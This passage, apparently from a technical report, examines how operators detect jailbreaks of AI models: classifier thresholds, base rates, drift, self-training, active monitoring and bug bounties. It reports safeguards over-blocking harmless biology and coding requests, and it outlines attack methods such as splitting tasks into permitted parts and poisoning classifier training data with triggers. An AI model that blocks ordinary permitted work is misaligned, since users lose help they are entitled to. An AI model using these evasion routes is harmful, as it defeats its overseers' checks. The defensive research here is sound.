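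OpenAI also uses probes in GPT-5.6, but the first stage of its biology safeguard only checks whether the topic is biology. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising a jailbreak, so such a first stage should miss fewer attacks. But it also sends harmless questions, such as students' homework about cells, to the next stage, which raises $p$ and the cost.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

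Claude Fable 5 has a similar two-stage safeguard against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Anthropic began with examples of harmful exchanges, added versions that resembled the jailbreaks it feared most, and then repeatedly added attacks written by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because those could do the most damage.

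In one test, the model tried to turn known browser vulnerabilities into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The delay may matter if the early turns already contain useful work. An outside tester, 10a Labs, found that the classifiers responded not just to risky keywords but also to the pattern of an operation once enough parts of it had appeared.

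Anthropic's classifiers distinguish four categories of cybersecurity request, which Anthropic published in July 2026:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
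| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The blocks in the last two rows come largely from a safety margin. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Suppose a request for an exploit scores 0.9, and a jailbreak lowers its score to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the disguised request would get through. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would block it, but would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.8.

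Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users noticed. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* relays a security expert's complaint that even asking for "secure code" triggered the safeguards. The margin was even wider for biology, where Anthropic initially blocked almost all questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted blocked answers as wrong. The lower score overstates the loss to ordinary users, who usually get an answer from an older model instead, but it shows how much legitimate science fell inside the margin.

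Whether the margin was worth this drawback depends on how much harder it made attacks. Anthropic's automated red-teamer completed 5% of its short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its ordinary safeguards. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks for individual tasks and no universal one. However, the contest used Opus 4.8 protected by safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and contestants couldn't automate attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block.

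Anthropic has since reduced how many harmless requests it blocks. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85%. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before.

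### Where classifiers fail

Unfamiliar attacks remain the most serious weakness of classifiers. One outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed its own jailbreak within a few hours. At first it worked only for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete one. A test on public jailbreaks mostly measures whether the classifier has learned attacks that its developers could also collect. Accuracy can also decline after release as attackers and ordinary users change what they write.

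Dual-use requests are hard to classify because someone who intends to treat people and someone who intends to poison them may send the same request. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. More training examples can't show a classifier which intent is behind a request.

Attackers can exploit this ambiguity by dividing a harmful task into acceptable parts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the company Trajectory Labs tested the model for 74 hours and reported 11 possible breaches. In ten of them, the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. They didn't obtain a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

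Retraining can change decisions that nobody meant to change. The day after Fable 5's launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, and soon afterwards it got a normal answer, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. That change was an improvement, but the classifier that Anthropic trained after the bypass that led to the June suspension flagged more routine coding and debugging. To find such changes, the operator has to run the old and new classifiers on the same stored texts and examine the texts they classify differently.

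It may be impossible to tell why a classifier's decision changed. A constitution lists the developer's rules, but a score doesn't show which of them, if any, led to a particular block. Looking inside a probe doesn't help much either, since its score is a sum over thousands of activations, few of which have a meaning a person could name. A general-purpose model used as a judge can write out its reasons, but these may not be what produced the verdict. A programmer whose request was wrongly blocked may therefore have to guess which part to reword, much as an attacker would.

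## Signatures and classifiers compared when attacks are rare

Mistaken blocks like this programmer's are hard to avoid. Nearly everything people send to a chatbot is harmless, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

### How the base rate determines precision

Suppose an operator receives $N$ prompts, and a share $\pi$ of them (the base rate) are attacks. A detector with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ flags $r\pi N$ attacks and $f(1-\pi)N$ harmless prompts. Its precision is

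$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a prompt is an attack once the detector has flagged it. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives a simpler form:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{r}{f} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The factor $r/f$ depends on the detector, and the other factor depends only on the traffic. If attacks become ten times rarer, the ratio falls about tenfold. A detector that already catches most attacks can make up for this only by cutting its false positive rate, since recall can't exceed 100%.

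People tend to forget the base rate when they judge how much an alarm means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the idea to computer security. Its example is a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that caught both and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real.

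Axelsson expected the person in charge to start ignoring such a system. Research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have stopped trusting it by the time half its alarms were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, writes that people still don't clearly understand how low a false alarm rate has to be.

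Signatures did better than anomaly detectors in Axelsson's analysis. In an earlier version of the article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) doubted that even rules written in advance could catch half of all intrusions with only 1 false alarm per 100,000 events. By 2000, the best signature-based system had come close to that target in tests, while the anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high. However, the harmless traffic in the signature test may have been too uniform to trigger many false alarms.

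### How rare jailbreaks are

WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot, provides a rough base rate for jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* identified 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 WildChat prompts, or 0.27%. The researchers had Mistral, an open-weight model, answer every prompt, used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick out harmful replies, and then read the 1,200 prompts that led to those replies.

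This method misses jailbreak attempts that Mistral refused and those whose replies the tool classified as harmless, so the true share in the sample was probably higher than 0.27%. A count of only 54 is also compatible with an underlying rate of about 0.21% to 0.36%. The 0.27% figure is a rough lower bound for one chatbot in 2023, and other services may have very different users. An assistant inside a company, for example, may receive far fewer attacks.

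More recently, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ refused 0.05% of production traffic, including requests it refused by mistake. This gives some indication of how common jailbreak attempts are, but the system covers only a few dangerous subjects, so attempts of all kinds could be much more common.

### Four detectors on a million prompts

At a base rate of 0.27%, a million prompts contain 2,700 attacks and 997,300 harmless prompts. The table applies the formula to four detectors.

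| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Missed attacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 98% | 1% | 2,650 | 9,970 | 50 | 21% |
| Fixed classifier, stricter threshold | 95.8% | 0.1% | 2,590 | 1,000 | 110 | 72% |
| Classifier retrained weekly | 99.7% | 0.1% | 2,690 | 1,000 | 10 | 73% |
| Signature set (assumed figures) | 30% | 0.001% | 810 | 10 | 1,890 | 99% |

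The rates for the classifiers are measurements from *JailbreaksOverTime*. The rates for the signature set are only an illustration.

Most of the rise in precision from 21% to 73% comes from raising the threshold, which on the fixed classifier removes about 9,000 false alarms and lets through about 60 more attacks. Weekly retraining then catches those attacks and some others, but barely changes the precision. The classifiers' recall would probably be lower on live traffic, because most jailbreaks in the dataset reuse one of 76 templates with different payloads.

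The signature set has by far the highest precision, but a prompt that matches no signature is only slightly less likely to be an attack than the average prompt (about 0.19% compared with 0.27%). With the fixed classifier at its looser threshold, only about 0.005% of unflagged prompts are attacks.

The signatures' high precision also depends on the assumed false positive rate. Gakh and Bahsi's test of Vigil's YARA rules, for example, couldn't rule out a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, the signature set would raise about 3,000 false alarms and its precision would be 21%, no better than the fixed classifier's. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001%, an operator would need to test about 300,000 harmless prompts and get no matches. No public test of signatures is close to that size, but a large service could check that many stored prompts.

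Precision also depends on the share of prompts that are jailbreaks. If one in six were, as in the full JailbreaksOverTime dataset, the fixed classifier's precision would be 95%. If only 0.05% were, it would be under 5%, compared with 33% for the retrained classifier and 94% for the assumed signature set.

### Why average accuracy scores mislead

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

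A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good recall at the threshold an operator would use. Suppose 6% of harmless prompts score above every attack of a certain kind, and the other 94% score below all of them. The AUROC for that kind of attack is 0.94. But if the operator can accept a false positive rate of at most 5%, the threshold has to be above every attack's score, and the detector catches none of them.

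*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found real cases much like this. The study tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, including a simple probe, on four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using attacks from twelve families of published jailbreaks. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmful and harmless examples. On Llama 2, its AUROC was 0.942 for a family of attacks that append a specially constructed string to the request. It caught 11% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

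The results were worse at a stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts. No internal detector had an average recall above 41.6% across the twelve families, though average AUROC reached 0.962. If 0.27% of prompts were attacks, about 10% of the prompts flagged by a detector with 41.6% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be attacks.

False positive rates and recall also depend heavily on which harmless prompts the operator uses to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues first set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy, purpose-written instructions. When they applied those thresholds to ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, the probe flagged 12–20% of the harmless prompts, depending on the model, and MTK flagged 12–27%. Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat instead brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but the probe's average recall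 fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. An operator who relied on the Dolly results would therefore have been wrong to expect few false alarms and high recall together.

These recall figures are weak evidence about the probes that Anthropic and Google run, because those probes protect much larger models and the test's probe learned from only 1,600 examples. The attackers in the study also did not try to evade the detectors, so recall could be even lower against attackers who do. The lesson about thresholds still applies to any detector that produces a score. Its operator needs to know its recall for each kind of attack, at a false positive rate measured on the operator's own traffic.

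### Specialised detectors and general-purpose models

A general-purpose model with a one-line instruction can beat small specialised classifiers. For their 2025 benchmark, BELLS, Mariaccia and colleagues asked six general models whether prompts were harmful and compared them with five specialised products. The test had 990 plain prompts, a third of them harmless, and more than 5,000 disguised ones. Every general model scored above every specialised product, and GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.926. The best product, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820 and was a general model, GPT-3.5, with elaborate instructions.

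The overall score is a poor guide to performance when attacks are rare. According to Mariaccia and colleagues, half of it depends on avoiding false positives on plain harmless prompts, and a quarter each on catching plain and disguised harmful ones. A detector that never flags anything would therefore score 0.5. GPT-4's false positive rate of 1.5% lowered its score by less than 0.01. But in a million prompts with 2,700 attacks, that rate would produce about 15,000 false positives, and GPT-4's precision would be about 14%.

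The 2026 successor, BELLS-O, tested 33 newer systems and found specialised classifiers and general models more evenly matched. On plain harmful requests, the specialised classifier Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% and took 0.19 seconds per prompt. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference, and took 0.72 seconds. General models still raised fewer false alarms on harmless disguised prompts, but the typical one took 37 times as long as the typical specialised detector. Newer general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of harmless disguised prompts, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5.

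Waibl and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.0% for Qwen3Guard on plain requests, but they had only 300 harmless prompts. That result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. The benchmark can rule out detectors that flag too much, but it can't identify one with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Neither benchmark included a set of text signatures. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) comes closer by comparing stored examples with a trained classifier. Its detector groups the embeddings of harmful and harmless texts into clusters, stores the centre of each, and compares a new text's distances to the nearest harmful and harmless centres. On all four datasets tested, the detector's AUROC was within 0.017 of that of a classifier using the same embeddings.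 On datasets that neither method had trained on, the detector was 1.6 percentage points more accurate on average. Stored examples can therefore nearly match a trained classifier when they are compared using a good embedding model. But more than half of each test set was harmful, so these averages don't show which method would raise fewer false alarms in production.

### The two methods side by side

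The table compares signatures that match text with classifiers. It leaves out embedding lookup, which has features of both.

| | Signatures | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | Reliably catch copies that still fit the pattern | Catch most, but may lose some after retraining |
| New attacks | Miss nearly all new wording | Catch some, mainly those that resemble training examples |
| False alarms | Few if the pattern is long and specific, mostly from people quoting attacks | From below 0.1% to far above 10%, depending on the model, threshold and traffic |
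| Delay | About 1 ms or less | Almost none for a probe, about 50–400 ms for a small classifier, often longer for a general model |
| Cost | Little computation, but steady work for analysts | Training data, and computation on every prompt |
| Explainability | Shows the rule and the matching words | Usually gives only a score |
| Time to update | Short, since a new rule needs testing but no training | Longer, since it needs new examples, retraining and testing (a prompted general model needs only new instructions and testing) |

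Adding a signature leaves the existing ones working as before, but Tehabsim and colleagues showed that new examples can weaken a trained detector against other attacks. They replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful examples with prompts resembling the attacks it had missed, and reset the threshold. On Llama 3, MTK's recall on those attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average recall on the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, recall fell from 44% to 32% on the targeted attacks and from 47% to 10% on the others.

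### What happens when either or both must flag

An operator with two detectors can act when either flags a prompt or only when both do. Requiring just one flag raises recall and adds false alarms, and requiring both does the opposite. If the detectors' errors are independent, the combined rates are:

| | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either flags | $1-(1-r_1)(1-r_2)$ | $1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)$ |
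| Both flag | $r_1 r_2$ | $f_1 f_2$ |

Assuming that detectors err independently is risky, because they often misclassify the same prompts. Suppose an operator runs two classifiers, each with 98% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The next table shows the results for the same million prompts if the classifiers' errors are independent, and if each classifier also makes half of the other's errors.

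| Rule | Errors | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | – | 2,650 | 9,970 | 21% |
| Either flags | Independent | 2,700 | 19,850 | 12% |
| Either flags | Half shared | 2,670 | 14,960 | 15% |
| Both flag | Independent | 2,590 | 100 | 96% |
| Both flag | Half shared | 2,620 | 4,990 | 34% |

Assuming independence does most damage when both must flag. The operator would expect 100 false alarms and get about 5,000.

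Real detectors do make some of the same errors. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, 17 of 19 detectors caught fewer than half of the prompts whose words were drawn in ASCII art. Adding more of those detectors would help little against such prompts.

*JailbreaksOverTime* tested a rule that flags a prompt if either the paper's retrained classifier or a monitor flags it. The monitor checks whether a suspected jailbreak template makes a model misbehave. It caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts but only about 43% of those the classifier missed. Together, the two had 99.9% recall and a 1.1% false positive rate, compared with 99.8% and 1% for the classifier alone. If their false positives had been independent, the combined rate would have been about 2%, so the two systems probably flagged many of the same harmless prompts.

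A second detector helps most when it catches attacks the first one misses, even if it is weak overall. When Tehabsim and colleagues allowed 1% false positives, none of the four internal detectors caught any of the attacks with appended strings on Llama 3. A much simpler check, which measures perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text), caught all of them because the strings look like gibberish. It caught an average of only 16% across all twelve attack families, since most jailbreaks are written in fluent language.

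### Combining signatures with a classifier

Signatures work well in a rule that flags a prompt when either detector does, because they add few false alarms. With the assumed signature set and the fixed classifier at its looser threshold, signatures add at most 10 false alarms to the classifier's 9,970. The gain in recall depends on how much the two detectors' catches overlap. If the classifier already catches every prompt that matches a signature, recall stays at 98%. If analysts write signatures specifically for attacks that the classifier misses, recall could in principle approach 100%. An operator should therefore judge a new signature by how many additional attacks it catches, not by its total number of matches.

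Requiring both detectors to flag a prompt makes less sense as a general rule, because it limits recall to the signatures' 30%. It may not remove many of the signatures' false alarms either, since a template quoted in full may well trigger both detectors. A million prompts would produce about 0.1 false alarms if the detectors' errors were independent, and 10 if they overlapped completely.

The simplest arrangement checks signatures first and sends whatever doesn't match to the classifier. This flags the same prompts as running both on everything and flagging a prompt if either one does, and the operator immediately learns which template a matching prompt uses. Running the classifier on the 820 or so matching prompts is still worthwhile, because its scores show whether it has learned to recognise the attack.

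Signatures can also correct errors that a classifier makes repeatedly. If the classifier keeps missing a certain jailbreak template, an analyst can add a rule that flags it until the next retraining. Signatures can also correct false alarms. If hundreds of students paste the same exercise about jailbreaks into a chatbot and the classifier flags every copy, the operator can store a hash of the exercise and let exact copies through. Exempting every prompt that contains a certain phrase would be dangerous, because an attacker could add the phrase to any prompt.

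Prompts that only one method flags are good candidates for human review, but the classifier produces far more of them than the signatures do. If errors are independent, the signatures in this example flag about 26 prompts per million that the classifier passes, 16 of them attacks. A reviewer can read all of these, and each is evidence of either a gap in the classifier or a flaw in a rule. The classifier flags about 11,800 prompts per million that the signatures pass, of which about 1,850 are attacks. Few operators have enough reviewers to read that many, so a slower, more accurate model has to examine them first. Reviewers can then read the cases it is uncertain about and a random sample of the rest.

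## How detectors age and how new jailbreaks are found

A detector's recall and false positive rate can change after release because attackers adopt new templates and ordinary users start asking for different things. Researchers call this drift. Operators therefore have to update their detectors, and they need ways to find attacks that the current version misses.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* measures drift using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts are real requests from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub.

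The other 3,000 simulate what people might have sent. The Internet Archive had saved 188 copies of JailbreakChat's data, including users' votes. From these, the researchers took 76 templates and estimated each one's daily popularity. They assumed that novices choose a template with a probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), while experienced users follow trends and choose in proportion to how fast a template is gaining votes.

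Suppose template A has 300 votes and gains one a day, while template B has 100 and gains nine a day. A novice chooses A 75% of the time, and an experienced user chooses B 90% of the time. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks, each equally likely to come from a novice or an experienced user. They put a different harmful request in each template so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising a few common requests.

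The researchers trained a classifier, built from the small open-weight model Llama 3.2 3B, on the first month of data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. An operator could easily overlook this decline. At WildChat's base rate of 0.27%, a random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about 27 jailbreaks, and after nine months the classifier would miss only one or two of them.

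New attacks can also cause more false alarms. Ming and colleagues tested Sangfor's guardrail on a style of role-play jailbreak that began getting past it in 2026. The guardrail caught 97.4% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. On requests for help with gambling, which the guardrail's training hadn't covered, it caught only 42.6% of the harmful prompts.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

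The obvious remedy is to label new prompts and retrain, but labelling all of a chatbot's traffic by hand would cost far too much. The *JailbreaksOverTime* researchers tried self-training, in which the detector supplies the labels:

1. Train the detector on one month of prompts that people have labelled.
2. Let it label every prompt that arrives during the next week.
3. Add those prompts to the training data, treating the labels as correct.
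4. Retrain on all the data so far, and use the new version for the following week.

At a 0.1% false positive rate, self-training cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining every week on correct labels for every prompt did no better. The 4% figure has a margin of error of two percentage points, so self-training clearly helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

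Self-training works when attacks change gradually. Suppose a reworded template lowers the detector's score from 0.99 to 0.8. The detector still labels the template a jailbreak, and retraining on that label adapts the detector to the new wording before the next small change.

This depends on a good start and frequent updates. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | Never retrained | Own labels | Correct labels |
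|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

With only a week of human labels, weekly self-training helped a little and monthly self-training hardly at all. With a full month of labels, monthly retraining was enough, and recall in the last month of data was still 99.7% at a 0.1% false positive rate. The researchers ran most of these comparisons only once, so differences of a percentage point or two may be due to chance.

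Attempts to save computing time lowered recall. When the researchers retrained the detector only on the half of the prompts it was least sure about, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below that of the detector they never retrained. The detector probably mislabels uncertain prompts most often, so training only on those prompts gives it a higher share of wrong labels. TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, reached 99.7% recall with correct labels but only 94.6% with labels it generated itself.

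### When self-training fails

Self-training can't correct a mistake that the detector makes consistently. If the detector passes a completely new template, every copy enters the training data labelled as harmless. Retraining then teaches the detector to keep passing it. *ADAPT* (2025) describes the same problem in malware detection and calls it "self-poisoning".

A sudden new type of jailbreak could realistically get past existing detectors. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that guardrails such as Llama Guard stopped as few as 12% of jailbreaks whose type was not in their training data.

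Attackers may also corrupt the training data deliberately, which the self-training experiments didn't test. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker who controls only the jailbreak examples in an automatic update system can make the classifier flag chosen kinds of harmless text or pass jailbreaks that contain a chosen trigger. To make poisoning harder, Sangfor has a person confirm each new threat before its automated system generates training data from it.

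### Active monitoring

*JailbreaksOverTime* also proposes a way to find new jailbreaks by what they do instead of how they are worded. It relies on the fact that a universal jailbreak works with many payloads. The researchers call it active monitoring, and it has five steps:

1. OpenAI's moderation tool checks the model's reply, and the monitor keeps only exchanges with a harmful one.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, separates the template from the payload. It did this correctly in 95% of the researchers' test cases.
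3. The monitor inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, one at a time, and sends each result to Mistral. Each request asks for a different kind of harm, and Mistral normally refuses all ten.
4. The moderation tool checks the ten replies, and the monitor counts the different kinds of harm in them.
5. If there are at least five kinds, the monitor flags the template as a jailbreak.

The monitor counts kinds of harm because counting harmful replies would be misleading. A long story written to elicit explicit content may keep doing so whatever request the monitor inserts. All ten replies would then be harmful, but in only one way, so the monitor wouldn't flag the story. If Mistral refuses every request, the count is zero.

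At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that drew harmful replies. (The paper's introduction once misprints 4.1% as the recall.) Active monitoring missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, partly because its first step discards attempts that failed or had harmless payloads. The self-trained classifier missed 0.2% of all attempts at the same false positive rate.

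Active monitoring did much better on attacks unlike those in the training data. The researchers tested it on GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that search automatically for text that makes a model comply. The recall figures below cover only the prompts that drew harmful replies.

| Attack | Prompts | Share with a harmful reply | Recall of active monitoring | Recall of the self-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
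| GCG | 1,200 | 74% | 79% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 77% | 51% | 10% |

Most of the remaining misses occurred because GPT-4o-mini couldn't isolate the template when part of the prompt was gibberish. On the main dataset, active monitoring also caught three-quarters of the jailbreaks that got past the classifier and drew harmful replies.

Its false positives had two main causes. Mistral sometimes answers plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak involved, and it then tends to answer the ten test requests too. The moderation tool also makes mistakes, such as flagging a shortened social media profile of a self-described "amateur shark wrestler".

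With a 1% false positive rate and WildChat's base rate, only about one flag in five would be a real jailbreak. The researchers therefore suggest using active monitoring to point analysts to possible new attacks, and doubt that its flags are accurate enough for retraining a classifier automatically. Active monitoring also takes a lot of computation. About 6% of the WildChat prompts drew a reply that the moderation tool flagged. At that rate, a million exchanges would require about 600,000 test replies, although fewer exchanges would get past the first step with a model that refuses more reliably than Mistral.

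### How far these results apply

The jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime* are three years old and aimed at much weaker models than today's. People wrote them by hand without knowing about the detector, and each fits in a single message. Someone who can test prompts against the detector could change their attacks abruptly, and self-training fails when attacks change abruptly. Attacks spread over a conversation may also drift differently from single-message ones.

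Votes on a website are only a rough guide to what people send to a chatbot, and the simulation's repeated sampling from 76 templates gives a self-training detector many chances to learn each one. The slow drift in this dataset is therefore weak evidence that jailbreaks drift slowly today. Active monitoring's accuracy stayed constant over the ten months, but it tests templates on Mistral, so an operator using it to protect a different model could miss a jailbreak that works on that model but not on Mistral.

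In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) question whether attackers and defenders are in an arms race. They analysed over two million conversations from six collections and found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary prompts. In WildChat, the complexity and toxicity of users' prompts stayed about the same over time, while the model's replies became less toxic.

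This is consistent with the evidence of drift, because a new template can use words that a detector has never seen without being more complex than the old one. Creo and colleagues also counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's text and the reply scored as toxic. This measure includes crude requests that use no jailbreak and misses politely worded jailbreaks. Their results suggest that ordinary users aren't inventing ever more elaborate attacks, but not that a fixed detector will keep working.

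More recent evidence suggests that detectors still need frequent updates. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had to update its guardrail to cover 15 new threats, including jailbreak techniques and harmful topics. The company's customers are mostly Chinese-speaking businesses, so other operators may see a different mix.

### Alarms for drift

Two studies from 2026 look for signs of drift without having people label new traffic. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) train probes to estimate, from a safety classifier's internal state, how likely each verdict is to be wrong. The system raises an alarm if the estimated error rate stays above its usual level for long enough.

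A test of the alarm on Llama Guard 3 began with 2,000 ordinary items. Over the next 19,000, the share of items from a category of harm that the probes hadn't seen rose steadily from zero to 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, after about 420 items from the new category.

A share of 11.5% is more than 40 times WildChat's base rate for jailbreaks. Such an alarm could reveal a large wave of attacks or a change in one customer's traffic, but it would probably react too late to a new jailbreak that few people use. The new material also covered unfamiliar topics rather than unfamiliar jailbreak techniques.

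Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test whether a series of attack prompts comes from any known method. Their detector, Persist-3, measures how far each prompt's activations are from those of known attacks. For each known method $k$, it then calculates

$$p_k = \frac{1 + m_k}{n_k + 1},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of stored comparison prompts for that method and $m_k$ is the number of them that are at least as far away. If four of 99 stored prompts are at least as far away, $p_k$ is 5/100 = 0.05, so the new prompt would be unusual for that method.

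Persist-3 converts this to $-\ln p_k$, here about 3.0, and averages the result over the last ten prompts. The average should be around 1 if the prompts come from method $k$. The detector takes the lowest average across all known methods and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold three times in a row. An attacker who switches from one known method to another may briefly raise the lowest average, but it will soon fall again.

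Persist-3 recognised 45.8% of unknown methods. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole series recognised 64.8%, but old prompts can keep affecting its result after the attacker changes method. When Qian and colleagues added either version to an existing detector, the combination intercepted 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, because it sent every prompt after the alarm for stricter review. Reviewing every later prompt is reasonable for a series made up of attacks, such as prompts from one suspicious account, but not for a chatbot's whole traffic.

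Operators also need to check whether their thresholds still suit ordinary traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts carried over better to a second such collection than thresholds set on tidy, purpose-written prompts did. The study compared datasets rather than time periods, but it is a good reason to reset thresholds regularly using recent traffic.

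### Groups of unusual conversations

Another way to find new attacks is to look for conversations unlike anything in the detector's training data. Sangfor's system computes an embedding of each conversation and averages its distance from the ten nearest training examples. It keeps the conversation if this average is higher than for 99% of the training examples. It then groups similar conversations and sends groups of at least 30 to analysts, who decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in use, or noise. The minimum size means analysts review far fewer isolated oddities, but it delays the discovery of attacks that few people use.

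Ming and colleagues use this method for new harmful topics. They consider automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable because the techniques vary so much. *AdaptiveGuard*, however, treats unfamiliar prompts as possible new jailbreaks, and it recognised 96% of new ones in its own tests. When Ming and colleagues tried it on six threats from Sangfor's traffic, it detected four but missed two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language. Unfamiliar wording may therefore be a useful sign of a jailbreak, but it doesn't reveal new harmful requests stated plainly.

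Grouping can also reveal abuse that spans many accounts. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that summarises conversations, groups them by meaning and labels each group. One large group came from many accounts that used the same complex prompt structure to get Claude to produce sexually explicit role-play. Staff investigated and removed the accounts. The system also grouped some attempts formatted in ways that simple string matching would have missed.

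Anthropic used the same groups to look for gaps in its classifiers. It had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was and compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags. The classifiers flagged only 31% of one group of role-play conversations on sensitive themes, which suggested that they were missing some violations. They also wrongly flagged conversations about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But *Clio* warns that the method can't find rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

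### Bug bounties, researchers and forums

Operators can pay people to find jailbreaks before the attacks appear in their own traffic. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Participants get free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's latest public model. The programme also accepts reports of jailbreaks that are already public. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) became a permanent private programme in July 2026, and the company doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

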